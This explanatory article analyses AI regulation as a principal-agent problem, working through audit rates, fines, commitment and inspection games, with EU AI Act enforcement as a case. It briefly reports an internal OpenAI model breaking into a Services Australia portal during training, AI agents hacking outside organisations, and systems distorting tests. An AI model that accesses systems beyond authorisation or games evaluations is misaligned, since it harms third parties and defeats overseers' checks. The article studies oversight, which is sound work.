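# Regulating developers who know more than the regulator: audits, misreporting and the limits of verification

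## What does the developer know that the regulator does not?

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, that knows more and wants something different. Shareholders have this problem with managers, and voters have it with politicians. In the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), the principal is the regulator and the agent is the developer, the company that builds the system. ("Agent" here does not mean an "AI agent", a program that carries out tasks on its own.) The regulator wants safe systems released and dangerous ones withheld. The developer may want the same, but it also earns money from a release and can lose customers if it delays one for further testing.

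Even when both sides of such a relationship behave well, the principal spends money on checking, and the agent may spend money to make itself believable, for instance by posting a deposit. Some loss remains because checks are imperfect and a dangerous system occasionally gets through. More checking reduces that loss, and much of the theory concerns how much checking is worth the money.

### What stays inside the company

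The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers know what data they trained a model on, which safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests, and that much of this never becomes public. Training records matter because data shape a model's behaviour. Researchers have shown that filtering the data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats, so a regulator that cannot see whether the developer filtered anything lacks useful evidence of whether the model has that knowledge. An outsider cannot find out by building a copy, since a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold these records, such as protecting trade secrets and security, but withholding them can also hide the use of unlicensed data.

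Failed tests are even harder to see from outside. The developer chooses which scores to publish, and the reader cannot tell whether a score came from the first attempt or the tenth, or how the model did on tests that the developer left out.

A developer also has models that nobody outside has used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three at the developer Anthropic, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. The names come from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks. Anthropic redacted from the report most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative. Staff who work with such models also form opinions of them. The Indian Express reported that in informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's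 most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That estimate is rough, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Still, the impressions of people who use a model every day may be the earliest sign that something about it has changed, and a regulator doesn't have them.

The developer knows more than the regulator about how a model is used and controlled, as well as what it can do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts the information that developers should disclose about models in internal use into four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Two companies with equally capable models could pose quite different risks if one lets its model run unattended on the company's own code and the other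 does not.

A regulator may not even know that a system exists. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in the law. To establish its authority over an internal system, a regulator needs facts such as how much computing power was used to train it, what it can do and how the company uses it. But the regulator cannot compel the company to disclose those facts until it has established its authority. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged the broader problem in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that policymakers struggle to judge the pace of progress because most research happens inside the leading companies.

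### Hidden information, hidden action and shared ignorance

Hidden information is a fact about the system that the developer knows and the regulator doesn't, such as an undisclosed test result showing that a model can help a novice make a pathogen. Hidden action is something the developer does, or fails to do, out of the regulator's sight, such as cutting a round of safety testing from six weeks to two. To deal with hidden information, the regulator needs a way to make the developer disclose what it knows. Disclosure isn't enough to deal with hidden action, because even an honest report comes after the system has been carelessly built, so the regulator also needs a way to make the developer take care from the start.

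Some facts are unknown to the developer as well as the regulator. Bengio and colleagues class this shared ignorance as a gap in scientific understanding, separate from the information gap. They point out that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge in training, and that current tests do not reliably find dangerous capabilities before deployment. Fines cannot make a developer disclose what it does not know, and they can make matters worse if the law punishes only knowingly false statements, because a developer that would rather not know then has a reason to skip the test.

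One incident of 2026 contains all of this. In the early morning of 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI model with a research question about medical spending broke into a statistics portal at Services Australia, the government agency responsible for the Medicare health programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review that covered billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed the agency. On the company's own account, which Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) summarises, it had not identified the activity before mid-August. So for nearly eight weeks the ignorance was shared, and for the four weeks after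 that OpenAI knew and the Australians did not. (The email then sat in a public inbox for almost 36 hours before anyone at the agency looked at it, which is a problem of a humbler kind.)

The hidden action came earlier, in how tightly OpenAI restricted its models' internet access in June and how closely it watched them. An outsider could not have known either. The company has since added network restrictions and monitoring. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI conceded that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better.

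Services Australia was a victim here, not a regulator, but it received the kind of report a regulator receives. The email of 10 September stated that OpenAI's review had found no evidence of access to credentials. By 29 September, according to Anews, the company's account of what the model had accessed included credentials. OpenAI may have learned more in between, but the recipient of such a report cannot tell when it arrives whether an error in it is honest or deliberate.

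*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) treats the firm as agent and the regulator as principal, and shows that a regulator that cannot observe care and judges only by results risks punishing the firm for bad luck. If a lender uses an algorithm to decide who gets credit, for example, how many borrowers default depends on the algorithm, but also on who applies and on the state of the economy. Inspecting the algorithm after training and before deployment gets closer to what the firm decided, and it can happen before any harm does. It may also cost more, since the regulator may need the training data and the skill to evaluate a complicated model. This analysis only partly applies to a developer with a secret, because in the formal model the firm and the regulator both learn what the training data show. They disagree about what to do, and checking costs money, but neither can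 lie to the other about the data.

### Three kinds of report

When the developer knows something the regulator does not, the regulator has to ask whether the developer could have misreported it and, if so, what the developer stood to lose by doing so.

Verifiable evidence is evidence that a developer can withhold but cannot forge. Test logs would qualify if the regulator could confirm that nobody had altered them, and so would the model itself if the developer gave it to the regulator to run. The regulator can trust the evidence it sees, but the developer may not show it everything. For example, a developer with ten genuine test logs may submit only the seven that look good.

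In game theory, cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without giving anything up and that nobody can check. "Our researchers are not worried about this model" is an example. The statement may be true, but a developer whose researchers were worried could make it just as easily.

Other statements fall in between because they are costly to falsify. The developer can lie, but on average lying leaves it worse off than telling the truth. A declaration that carries a fine if false is one example, provided that somebody has a real chance of discovering the lie. Without that chance, the fine does not deter lying and the declaration is just cheap talk.

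METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of faster research and a staff survey. The nonprofit's reviewers had seen some of that material, while the public had only a summary. Regulators are often closer to the public's position than to the reviewers'. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, California's SB 53 requires large developers to submit confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Because the developer writes the summary, how far the regulator can rely on it depends on what the state can check and what happens to a developer that misreports.

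### A worked example

In a simple example, a developer has built one system and asks for permission to release it. Only the developer knows whether the system is safe or dangerous. The regulator knows only that one system in five is dangerous. Game theorists call the developer's private knowledge its type, so a developer with a dangerous system is a "dangerous type", whatever the developer's intentions.

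The developer reports either "safe" or "dangerous". If it reports "dangerous", the regulator blocks the release and imposes no fine. If it reports "safe", the regulator either allows the release or first pays for an audit, which examines the system itself. The audit may miss a danger. If it finds one, the regulator blocks the release and fines the developer for the false report. If it finds nothing, the release goes ahead.

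| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Probability that the system is dangerous | 0.2 |
| V | Value of a release to the developer | 100 |
| B | Benefit of a safe release to the public | 400 |
| H | Expected harm to the public from a dangerous release | 1,000 |
| c | Cost of an audit | 40 |
| d | Detection probability: the chance that an audit of a dangerous system finds the danger | 0.8 |
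| F | Fine for a false report of "safe" that an audit exposes | 300 |
| p | Audit rate: the probability that the regulator audits a report of "safe" | the regulator's choice |

The numbers are illustrative and their unit is arbitrary. Nobody has estimated them for a real model. The regulator takes the benefit to the public and subtracts the harm and its own spending on audits. It leaves out the developer's profit, and also the fine, which only transfers money.

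If the regulator blocks everything, the public gets 0. If it releases everything unchecked, the public gets 0.8 × 400 − 0.2 × 1,000 = 120 on average. If it knew what the developer knows, it would release only the safe systems, and the public would get 0.8 × 400 = 320 on average. The developer's information is therefore worth 200 to the public, five times the cost of an audit. A regulator without this information that had to choose between blocking and releasing everything would release, as long as the probability of danger was below B / (B + H) = 400 / 1,400, or about 0.29.

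A developer with a safe system reports "safe" and earns 100. A developer with a dangerous system earns nothing by admitting it and 100 by lying if no audit comes. If it is audited, it escapes detection one time in five and otherwise pays a fine of 300, for an average of 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 300 = −220. Without audits, a false report of "safe" carries no penalty. Any higher audit rate creates an expected penalty, and lying stops being profitable at some rate between zero and 100%.

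How much the regulator learns from a "safe" report depends on which developers make it. An equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy, and each side's beliefs match what the other actually does. In a pooling equilibrium both types act alike. Both would report "safe", and the regulator would still put the probability of danger at 0.2, as it did before the report. In a separating equilibrium the types act differently. Only developers with safe systems report "safe", so the regulator can believe the report. Mixtures are also possible. If half of the dangerous types lied and half confessed, one "safe" report in nine would be false.

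Under pooling, every developer reports "safe", so the regulator learns nothing from the report but can still learn from an audit. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that safe systems always pass an audit while dangerous ones pass a fifth of the time. If the system passes, the probability that it is dangerous drops from 20% to 0.04 / 0.84, a little under 5%.

Much also depends on commitment, the regulator's ability to bind itself in advance to an audit rule and follow it even when an audit no longer seems worth its cost. If the threat of audits makes every developer honest, each audit costs 40 and finds nothing, so the regulator is tempted to stop. A developer that expects the regulator to stop has no reason to stay honest.

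The example leaves out a good deal. The developer knows for certain whether its system is dangerous, so there is no shared ignorance. The probability of danger is 0.2 however careful the developer was, so there is no hidden action. The developer and regulator interact only once, so reputation plays no role, and no rival is racing to release first. Audits take no time and never raise a false alarm. The developer can do nothing to make the danger harder to find, and it can always afford the fine. The regulator knows that the system exists. All the harm comes after release, whereas the OpenAI model that broke into the Medicare portal did so during internal training and evaluation, so blocking its release would not have prevented the break-in.

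## How often must a regulator audit if it can bind itself in advance?

Suppose the regulator announces an audit rate before any developer reports, and every developer believes it will keep to that rate. A statute could fix the rate, or the regulator could choose whom to audit by public lottery. This is the regulator's best case, because it chooses the rate knowing how developers will respond. Whether a real regulator could keep this promise is doubtful, but the best case shows the least auditing that could deter misreporting.

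### The deterrence condition

A developer that reports "safe" about a dangerous system gets into trouble only if the regulator audits the report and the audit then finds the danger. The probability of both is pd. With probability 1 − pd the developer releases the system and earns V. If the audit exposes the lie, the developer loses the release and pays F. On average, lying therefore yields

(1 − pd)V − pdF

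Admitting the danger yields zero, so lying doesn't pay when this expression is zero or less. That rearranges to V ≤ pd(V + F), and then to

p ≥ V / (d(V + F))

In the example, the regulator must audit a fraction 100 / (0.8 × 400) = 0.3125 of "safe" reports, or a little under one in three. If the threat works, 80 developers in a hundred report "safe" and the regulator audits 25 of them. Each audit costs 40, so the average cost across all hundred developers is 10 per developer. The public gets 320 − 10 = 310 on average, compared with 120 without audits.

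The fine is essential because, without it, a developer that lies risks only a release it would have lost anyway by telling the truth. If F is zero, the required audit rate is 1/d, which is more than 100% unless audits catch every lie.

An audit rate cannot go above 100%, and this puts a limit on what auditing can do. Setting p = 1 in the condition gives d ≥ V / (V + F), which is 0.25 in the example. Below that detection probability, no audit rate deters. Take an audit that finds the danger one time in five. Even if the regulator audits every report, lying yields 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. Repeating the same weak audit on more developers won't help; the regulator needs a better audit or a higher fine. (Audits can miss a danger for many reasons, one of which is that the developer, or the system itself, distorts the test.)

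With a low fine, even a good audit can fail to deter lying. If the law caps F at 20, d must reach 100/120, or about 0.83. The example's audit has d = 0.8, so a developer certain to be audited still gains 4 on average by lying. Auditing is worthwhile anyway because it filters out dangerous systems, even though it doesn't deter developers from submitting them. If every dangerous type lies and the regulator audits everyone, it stops four dangerous systems in five, and the public gets 240, twice what it would get without audits.

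The example gives a developer with a dangerous system only two choices, to lie or to give up the release, but the developer might also be able to repair the system. If a repair costs 40, honesty is worth 60 instead of zero, and the audit rate needed drops to 40 / (0.8 × 400), or one report in eight. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) analyses this choice for institutions such as lenders, which score applicants on features that some applicants can fake. In its running example, an applicant fakes a statement of assets when the chance of detection is 5%, but earns a real credential instead when the chance is 40%.

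### Which reports to check, and why at random

Economists studied this problem in lending long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), Robert Townsend considered an investor who funds a project whose earnings only the entrepreneur can see, unless the investor pays to verify them. If the investor never verified, the entrepreneur would always claim to have earned too little to repay anything, so nobody would invest. Verifying every time would waste money. Under Townsend's assumptions, the best contract is ordinary debt, in which the entrepreneur owes a fixed sum and the investor verifies only if the entrepreneur fails to pay it.

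An entrepreneur who pays the fixed sum gains nothing by lying about what is left over, since the payment doesn't depend on it. The only lie that saves money is "I can't pay", so only that claim is worth checking. By the same reasoning, a safety regulator doesn't need to audit reports of "dangerous", because no developer with a safe system wants to call it dangerous. Unlike a lender, though, the regulator would have to check most reports. Defaults are usually the exception, whereas four in five honest developers report "safe", and auditing all of them would cost 32 per developer.

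Under Townsend's debt contract, the principal verifies a given report either always or never. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png, in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989), let the principal audit with some probability in between, and they favoured random audits. In the example, lying is worth −220 to a developer who is sure to be audited, and anything below zero is enough to deter it. The regulator can therefore audit less often and still deter lying, which cuts its bill from 32 to 10 per developer. This works only if developers can't predict who will be audited next. If the regulator audited every third developer in a known order, it would audit often enough, but the other two could lie without being caught.

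### Higher fines and fewer audits

If a high fine allows a lower audit rate, the regulator might go further in the same direction. Gary Becker made the classic case in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Catching offenders uses up real resources, whereas a fine only moves money from one party to another. Society can therefore save by catching fewer offenders and fining each of them more. The deterrence condition gives these figures for the example's audit, with d at 0.8:

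| Fine (F) | Lowest d at which any audit rate deters | Audit rate needed | Audit cost per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | no rate is enough | – |
| 25 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 32 |
| 150 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 16 |
| 300 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 1.3 |

Taken to its limit, the argument implies that a regulator should set enormous fines and almost never audit. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti note that agents in their model respond only to the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty. Without a cap on the penalty, an institution could therefore let the probability of detection shrink towards zero while raising the penalty without bound.

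Two things supply a cap. One is statute, since most laws set a maximum fine. The other is the developer's bank balance. A fine of 3,000 on a company that owns 150 is really a fine of 150, and the audit rate needed is then 50% instead of 4%. A regulator that read the fine off the statute book and set its audit rate accordingly would deter nobody with so little to lose. (Deposits and liability rules can change how much a developer stands to lose.)

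The audit rate needed to deter misreporting depends on the value of the release as well as the fine. If a release is worth 1,200 to the developer, a fine of 300 deters only if the regulator audits every report. If the release is worth more than that, no audit rate is enough. A fixed fine is therefore weakest against the developer with the most valuable system. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti study a related case, in which agents differ in what they lose when an audit exposes them. The best uniform audit rate deters only some of these agents, so some remaining cheating does not prove that the regulator chose the wrong rate.

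The example assumes that audits never raise false alarms. When they do, high fines also hurt innocent developers. Suppose an audit wrongly condemns 2% of safe systems. If the fine is 300 and audits are just frequent enough to deter cheating, one honest developer in 160 loses its release and pays the fine. If the fine is 3,000, audits can be rarer, and this happens to one in 1,240. The average loss per honest developer is 2.5 in both cases, but the larger fine could ruin the company that pays it. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, an institution that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little detection, while a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more detection. The planner would also audit only enough to deter cheating, because any further audits would only add costs and false accusations.

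### Auditing by record

A regulator that cannot raise its fines can instead use a developer's record to decide how often to inspect it. Winston Harrington's *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) uses this idea to try to explain why most American firms seemed to comply with environmental regulations most of the time, even though agencies seldom inspected them and fined them even less often. In his model, the regulator sorts firms into two groups by record and inspects the group with bad records more often. A firm moves into that group when an inspector catches it in violation, and complying gives it a chance to move out. Because of that chance, a firm in the group may comply even when the expected fine is smaller than the cost of complying.

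In an example with the same fine of 20, each developer brings a new system every year. The regulator audits one "safe" report in ten from developers in good standing and every "safe" report from developers under watch. A watched developer returns to good standing after one year in which no audit exposes a lie. Under watch, lying about a dangerous system still gains 4 on average, but four times in five the audit exposes the lie and the developer stays under watch. The developer will therefore admit the danger if returning to good standing is worth more than 5 to it. Returning is worth about 18, which is what a developer in good standing can expect to gain in a year by lying whenever its system is dangerous.

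So a fine too small to deter anyone in a single encounter now keeps the watched developers honest. It does so only because developers in good standing get away with lying, and the watched ones want to rejoin them. In this example, an audit exposes a developer in good standing about once in sixty years. Nearly all developers are in good standing nearly all the time, and the public gets about 135 per developer a year, compared with 240 if the regulator audited every report and kept the same fine.

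Being under watch might itself hurt a developer, for instance by delaying every release, and that would help to deter developers in good standing too. But with one report in ten audited, the loss would have to be about 1,130 to deter them, more than the value of eleven releases. Harrington's scheme suits an agency with thousands of small polluters and a few inspectors, but it is much less suitable for regulating a handful of AI developers if a single dangerous release can do great harm.

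### More than two types

The example has only two types, safe and dangerous. A regulator might instead sort systems into several risk tiers and allow wider release for the safer ones, so a developer that lies could choose which false tier to report. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study this kind of problem in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*. Their main case is an American benefits programme in which applicants qualify only if they claim less than $2,000 in countable assets, and the agency can check only some of the claims. In their model, the principal commits to an audit rate for each type an agent might report, and agents see these rates before deciding what to report.

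In their model, the value of a lie depends on the type the agent claims to be, not on its true type, so all liars agree on which lie is best. The value of that lie sets a threshold. Types whose honest payment is above the threshold tell the truth, and the rest all tell that lie.

Suppose that an honest report is worth 20 to a developer in the bottom tier, 60 in the middle tier and 100 in the top tier. A developer caught by an audit loses 200 for falsely claiming the top tier and 150 for falsely claiming the middle one. If the regulator audits 30% of top-tier claims and 20% of middle-tier claims, falsely claiming the top tier is worth 100 − 60 = 40 on average, and falsely claiming the middle tier is worth 60 − 30 = 30. Middle-tier developers report honestly, because that is worth 60 to them, but bottom-tier developers claim the top tier, because honesty is worth only 20. If the regulator raises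 only the top rate, to 41%, falsely claiming the top tier is worth 18, and bottom-tier developers claim the middle tier instead. To make them honest, the regulator must also raise the middle rate, to about 27%. It never needs to audit bottom-tier claims, since nobody gains by falsely making one.

Das and colleagues assume that whenever several equilibria are possible, the agents settle into the one that is worst for the principal. This is pessimistic but reasonable, since the principal controls only the rule and cannot pick the equilibrium. Suppose a regulator has a fixed budget of 26 audits for a hundred developers, each a small part of the whole, and 20 of them are dangerous. If everyone is honest, there are 80 "safe" reports and the audit rate is 32.5%, which is enough to deter lying. If all 20 dangerous developers lie, there are 100 "safe" reports and the rate falls to 26%, which is too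 low to deter them. Each liar lowers the audit rate for the others, and both outcomes are equilibria. To rule out the bad one, the regulator needs the capacity for 32 audits, even though it will carry out only about 26 if everyone is honest. Das and colleagues prove more generally that, below a certain budget, everyone claiming the highest type is an equilibrium under every audit rule.

A best audit rate may not exist if the regulator plans for the worst equilibrium. In the running example, a dangerous type is indifferent between lying and confessing when the audit rate is exactly 0.3125. In the worst equilibrium at that rate, all dangerous types lie and the public gets 157.5. At any rate slightly above 0.3125, they all confess and the public gets almost 310. The regulator wants the lowest rate above 0.3125, but none exists, because there is always a lower one. Das and colleagues prove the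 point with their own example, in which the principal gets 1/4 at the threshold and nearly 15/8 just above it. They therefore give an algorithm that comes as close to the unreachable optimum as the principal likes.

The missing optimum does the regulator no real harm, because it can audit 32% of reports and lose only a quarter of a unit per developer. The jump at the threshold matters more, because a real regulator has only estimates of V and d. If it believes that d is 0.8 but the true value is 0.7, it needs to audit about 36% of reports. At 32%, every dangerous type lies and the public gets 152. Auditing slightly too much loses almost nothing by comparison, so an uncertain regulator should audit well above the rate it estimates it needs.

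The regulator can also be right not to deter misreporting at all. In one of Das and colleagues' simulations, when most agents have the highest type, the principal does better by letting every agent claim that type than by paying for the audits that would keep the rest honest. In the running example, audits cost more than the harm they prevent when fewer than about one system in eighty is dangerous. If the harm were larger than 1,000, the regulator should start auditing at a lower probability of danger.

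Becker's trade-off also holds in this richer setting. Das and colleagues show that a higher penalty never hurts the principal, who can cut the audit rate in proportion and keep the same equilibria at a lower cost. But they assume that audits always expose a lie and that the penalty is large enough to deter lying when an audit is certain. They therefore exclude low fines and imperfect audits, and leave noisy verification to future work.

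### The European Union's fines and audits

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, powers over the providers of general-purpose AI models. Christoph (2026) describes how these powers are meant to escalate in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The office can demand documents. If the documents are insufficient, or if its scientific panel raises an alert, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

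Whether that is a large F depends on V. If a release is worth 1% of a year's turnover to the developer, the maximum fine is three times the release's value, as in the running example, and an audit can deter lying if it finds the danger at least 25% of the time. If the release is worth 15% of turnover, the fine is only a fifth of its value (the case of F = 20), and the audit has to find the danger at least 83% of the time. The Commission's position is somewhat better, because it calculates the fine on worldwide turnover but can take away only the European market. If Europe accounts for a fifth of the second release's value, a lie to the Commission gains the developer only 3% of turnover, and a detection rate of 50% is enough.

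A maximum fine deters developers only to the extent that they expect to pay it. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on large online platforms that the Commission also enforces, gives some idea of how often a suspected breach leads to a fine. According to inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht*, the Commission had reached preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases and had fined three firms: AliExpress (€550 million), Temu (€200 million) and X (€120 million). Some of the other cases are still open, and in at least one the company made concessions, so three in twenty is a rough figure and may be too low. But if only three in twenty exposed lies led to a fine, a developer caught lying in the example would expect to pay 45 on average instead of 300. The regulator would then have to audit 86% of "safe" reports instead of 31%.

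The AI Office has had these powers since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the office's first choice is informal "technical compliance dialogues", with the formal powers available if those are not enough. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reports that rules on how providers must grant access for evaluations, and on proceedings that may end in a fine, followed on 10 August. Later that month the Commission used its powers for the first time. It demanded information from the leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

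In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) repeated the report without verifying it, and added that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the audit rate for models still in testing is zero, however large the fine is.

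On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained why. The companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some incidents from the press, and the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. She said that the Commission always starts by requesting information and that investigations are also possible, which suggests that the "investigation" reported in October had not gone much beyond questions. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* adds that every company had answered the August requests. News coverage up to early December mentions no fine and no compelled evaluation.

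The reply to a request for information is another report by the developer, so the request does not count as an audit in the deterrence condition. Still, The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* notes that refusing a request is itself finable, and Christoph writes that incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to fines. But the Commission needs evaluations or informants to discover that an answer is misleading. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that it has opened a channel for whistleblowers, and an insider may expose a lie that no audit would find.

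The AI Office's capacity also limits how often it could evaluate models. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The procedure also differs from random auditing in that an evaluation follows insufficient information or an alert, so a developer whose false answers are complete and plausible may never trigger one. According to Christoph, developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice can also expect fewer requests for information than non-signatories. This resembles Harrington's two groups, except that a developer enters the favoured group by signing a document, which one with something to hide can do as easily as any other. The Commission has not committed to evaluating any particular share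 of models, so developers have to guess how likely an evaluation is.

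## What happens when the regulator audits only if it seems worth the cost?

A regulator that has not committed to an audit rate decides whether to audit when the report arrives. The European Commission has made no such commitment. If the threat of audits has kept every developer honest, the 25 audits planned for every hundred developers will cost 1,000 and find no false reports, so the regulator would then do better to spend the money elsewhere. But developers can foresee this, and once they expect no audits, all 20 dangerous types lie.

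That can't last either, because if all 20 lie, one "safe" report in five is false, and an audit that costs 40 prevents 0.2 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 160 of harm on average. The regulator would then audit every report, and the dangerous types would go back to confessing. The only equilibrium is mixed: some of the dangerous types lie, and the regulator audits some of the reports.

### Solving for the number of liars

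Let r be the share of dangerous systems among the "safe" reports. An audit of one such report prevents rdH of harm on average and costs c. If rdH is greater than c, the regulator audits everything, and if it is smaller, the regulator audits nothing. It is willing to audit only some reports when the two are equal, which gives

r = c / (dH) = 40 / (0.8 × 1,000) = 0.05

So one "safe" report in twenty must be false. With 80 true reports, that means about 4.2 false ones, so about 21% of the 20 dangerous developers lie. For some of them to lie while others confess, both choices must be worth the same to them, which is zero. The deterrence condition therefore sets the audit rate at 0.3125 again.

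For this to happen, developers only need to differ in ways the regulator can't see, so that it can't tell which of the dangerous ones will lie. No developer has to decide at random whether to lie.

The committed and uncommitted regulators audit at the same rate, but only the uncommitted one receives false reports, in small but steady numbers. Without commitment, those reports are the regulator's only reason to audit. The table compares the two, with the loss measured against the 320 the public would get if the regulator knew everything.

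| | Commitment, fine 300 | No commitment, fine 300 | No commitment, fine 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous developers who lie | 0% | 21% | 21% |
| Audit rate | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | 0.125 |
| Undetected dangerous releases, share of all cases | 0% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| Harm per developer | 0 | 31.6 | 37.9 |
| Audit cost per developer | 10 | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Total loss per developer | 10 | 42.1 | 42.1 |

Audits catch only about one of the 4.2 liars. They help mainly by holding lying at 21% instead of 100%, so the public gets about 278 per developer, compared with 120 if the regulator never audited. If the regulator could commit to auditing in advance, the public would get another 32 per developer.

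### Why a higher fine doesn't reduce lying

Tripling the fine to 900 does not change the share of developers who lie. At the old audit rate, developers would expect to lose by lying, so fewer would do it. The regulator would then find fewer violations and audit less, until the audit rate fell to 0.125 and developers again expected neither to gain nor to lose by lying. The money saved on audits exactly offsets the extra harm from dangerous systems that go undetected. If the regulator could commit to an audit rate, the same increase in the fine would cut the total loss from 10 to 4.

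The political scientist George Tsebelis stated this conclusion in the title of a 1990 article, *Penalty Has No Impact on Crime*. In his game, inspectors choose the probability of detection in response to what criminals do, whereas in Becker's analysis society sets it along with the fine. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) note in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* that the gain from the crime doesn't affect the crime rate either. Likewise, a more valuable release in the example would lead to more audits but not to more lies.

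Anything that makes an audit more attractive to the regulator reduces lying. If an audit cost 20 instead of 40, 10% of dangerous developers would lie, and the total loss would halve. If audits caught every danger, 17% would lie. The regulator could also keep the fines it collects, which the running example rules out by treating a fine as a transfer. If a successful audit were worth H + F to the regulator, 16% would lie at a fine of 300 and 11% at a fine of 900, so a higher fine would then reduce lying.

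Expensive audits have the opposite effect. At a cost of qdH = 160, an audit barely pays for itself even if every dangerous developer lies. Above 160, the regulator audits nobody, every dangerous developer claims to be safe, and the public gets 120. If an audit cost 170, a committed regulator would spend 42.5 per developer to deter all lying, and the public would get 277.5 instead of 120.

### Arms inspectors and tax collectors

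Economists call problems of this kind inspection games. They began with the arms control negotiations of the 1960s, and Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, survey their later use in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, describes one of the first, by the mathematician Melvin Dresher. In Dresher's game, an inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods, and the other side, which can count the visits, wants to violate the agreement once without getting caught.

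If an inspector can make only one visit in two periods and always chooses the same period, a developer can violate the rules in the other. If the inspector gains as much from catching a violation as it loses from missing one, it should visit in the first period with probability one third.

Dresher's game was zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gained, the other lost. In such a game the inspector gains nothing by announcing these probabilities. But an arms inspector and the inspected country would both prefer no violation to one that is caught. In 1966 Michael Maschler took account of this and let the inspector announce an inspection rule and commit to it, which is known as inspector leadership. In von Stengel's version, the inspector keeps the same probabilities as before, but the inspectee now obeys the law as long as any visits remain, and the inspector is better off. The inspector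 announces only the rule and keeps the dates secret.

The condition that visits remain also matters for an AI regulator. If it has a yearly quota of audits and everybody can see that it has used them up by September, a developer with a dangerous system will wait until October to report. The regulator can avoid this by holding a separate lottery for each report to decide whether to audit it, provided it reserves enough money for reports that arrive late in the year.

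*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) applies inspector leadership to inspections that can raise false alarms. The inspectee still complies, under assumptions that Avenhaus and Okada call reasonable.

Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde analysed a tax version of this problem, with many possible lies instead of one, in *Equilibrium Verification and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Compliance* (1986). Their tax authority cannot commit to audits in advance, and it audits only when it expects to recover the cost. Suppose the tax rate is 30%, the penalty is another 30% of whatever income the taxpayer hid, and an audit costs 300. In equilibrium every taxpayer hides exactly 500, because an audit then recovers 0.6 × 500 = 300, exactly its cost. The authority can work out everyone's true income by adding 500 to the figure on the form, but it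 can't collect the missing tax without an audit to prove it. A higher penalty does reduce evasion here, because the authority keeps the penalty.

Fahad Khalil's *Auditing without Commitment* (1997) examines what contract a principal should offer if it knows it will audit only when an audit is worth its cost. The principal might be a government buying from a supplier that alone knows its costs. If the principal can commit to auditing, the usual advice is to order less than the efficient amount from a supplier that claims high costs, because this makes a false claim less profitable. Khalil found that without commitment the principal should order more than the efficient amount from such a supplier. A bigger order means more money to recover if the supplier lied, so the principal has a stronger reason to check. Some suppliers still lie, as some developers do in the example.

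### Do people behave this way?

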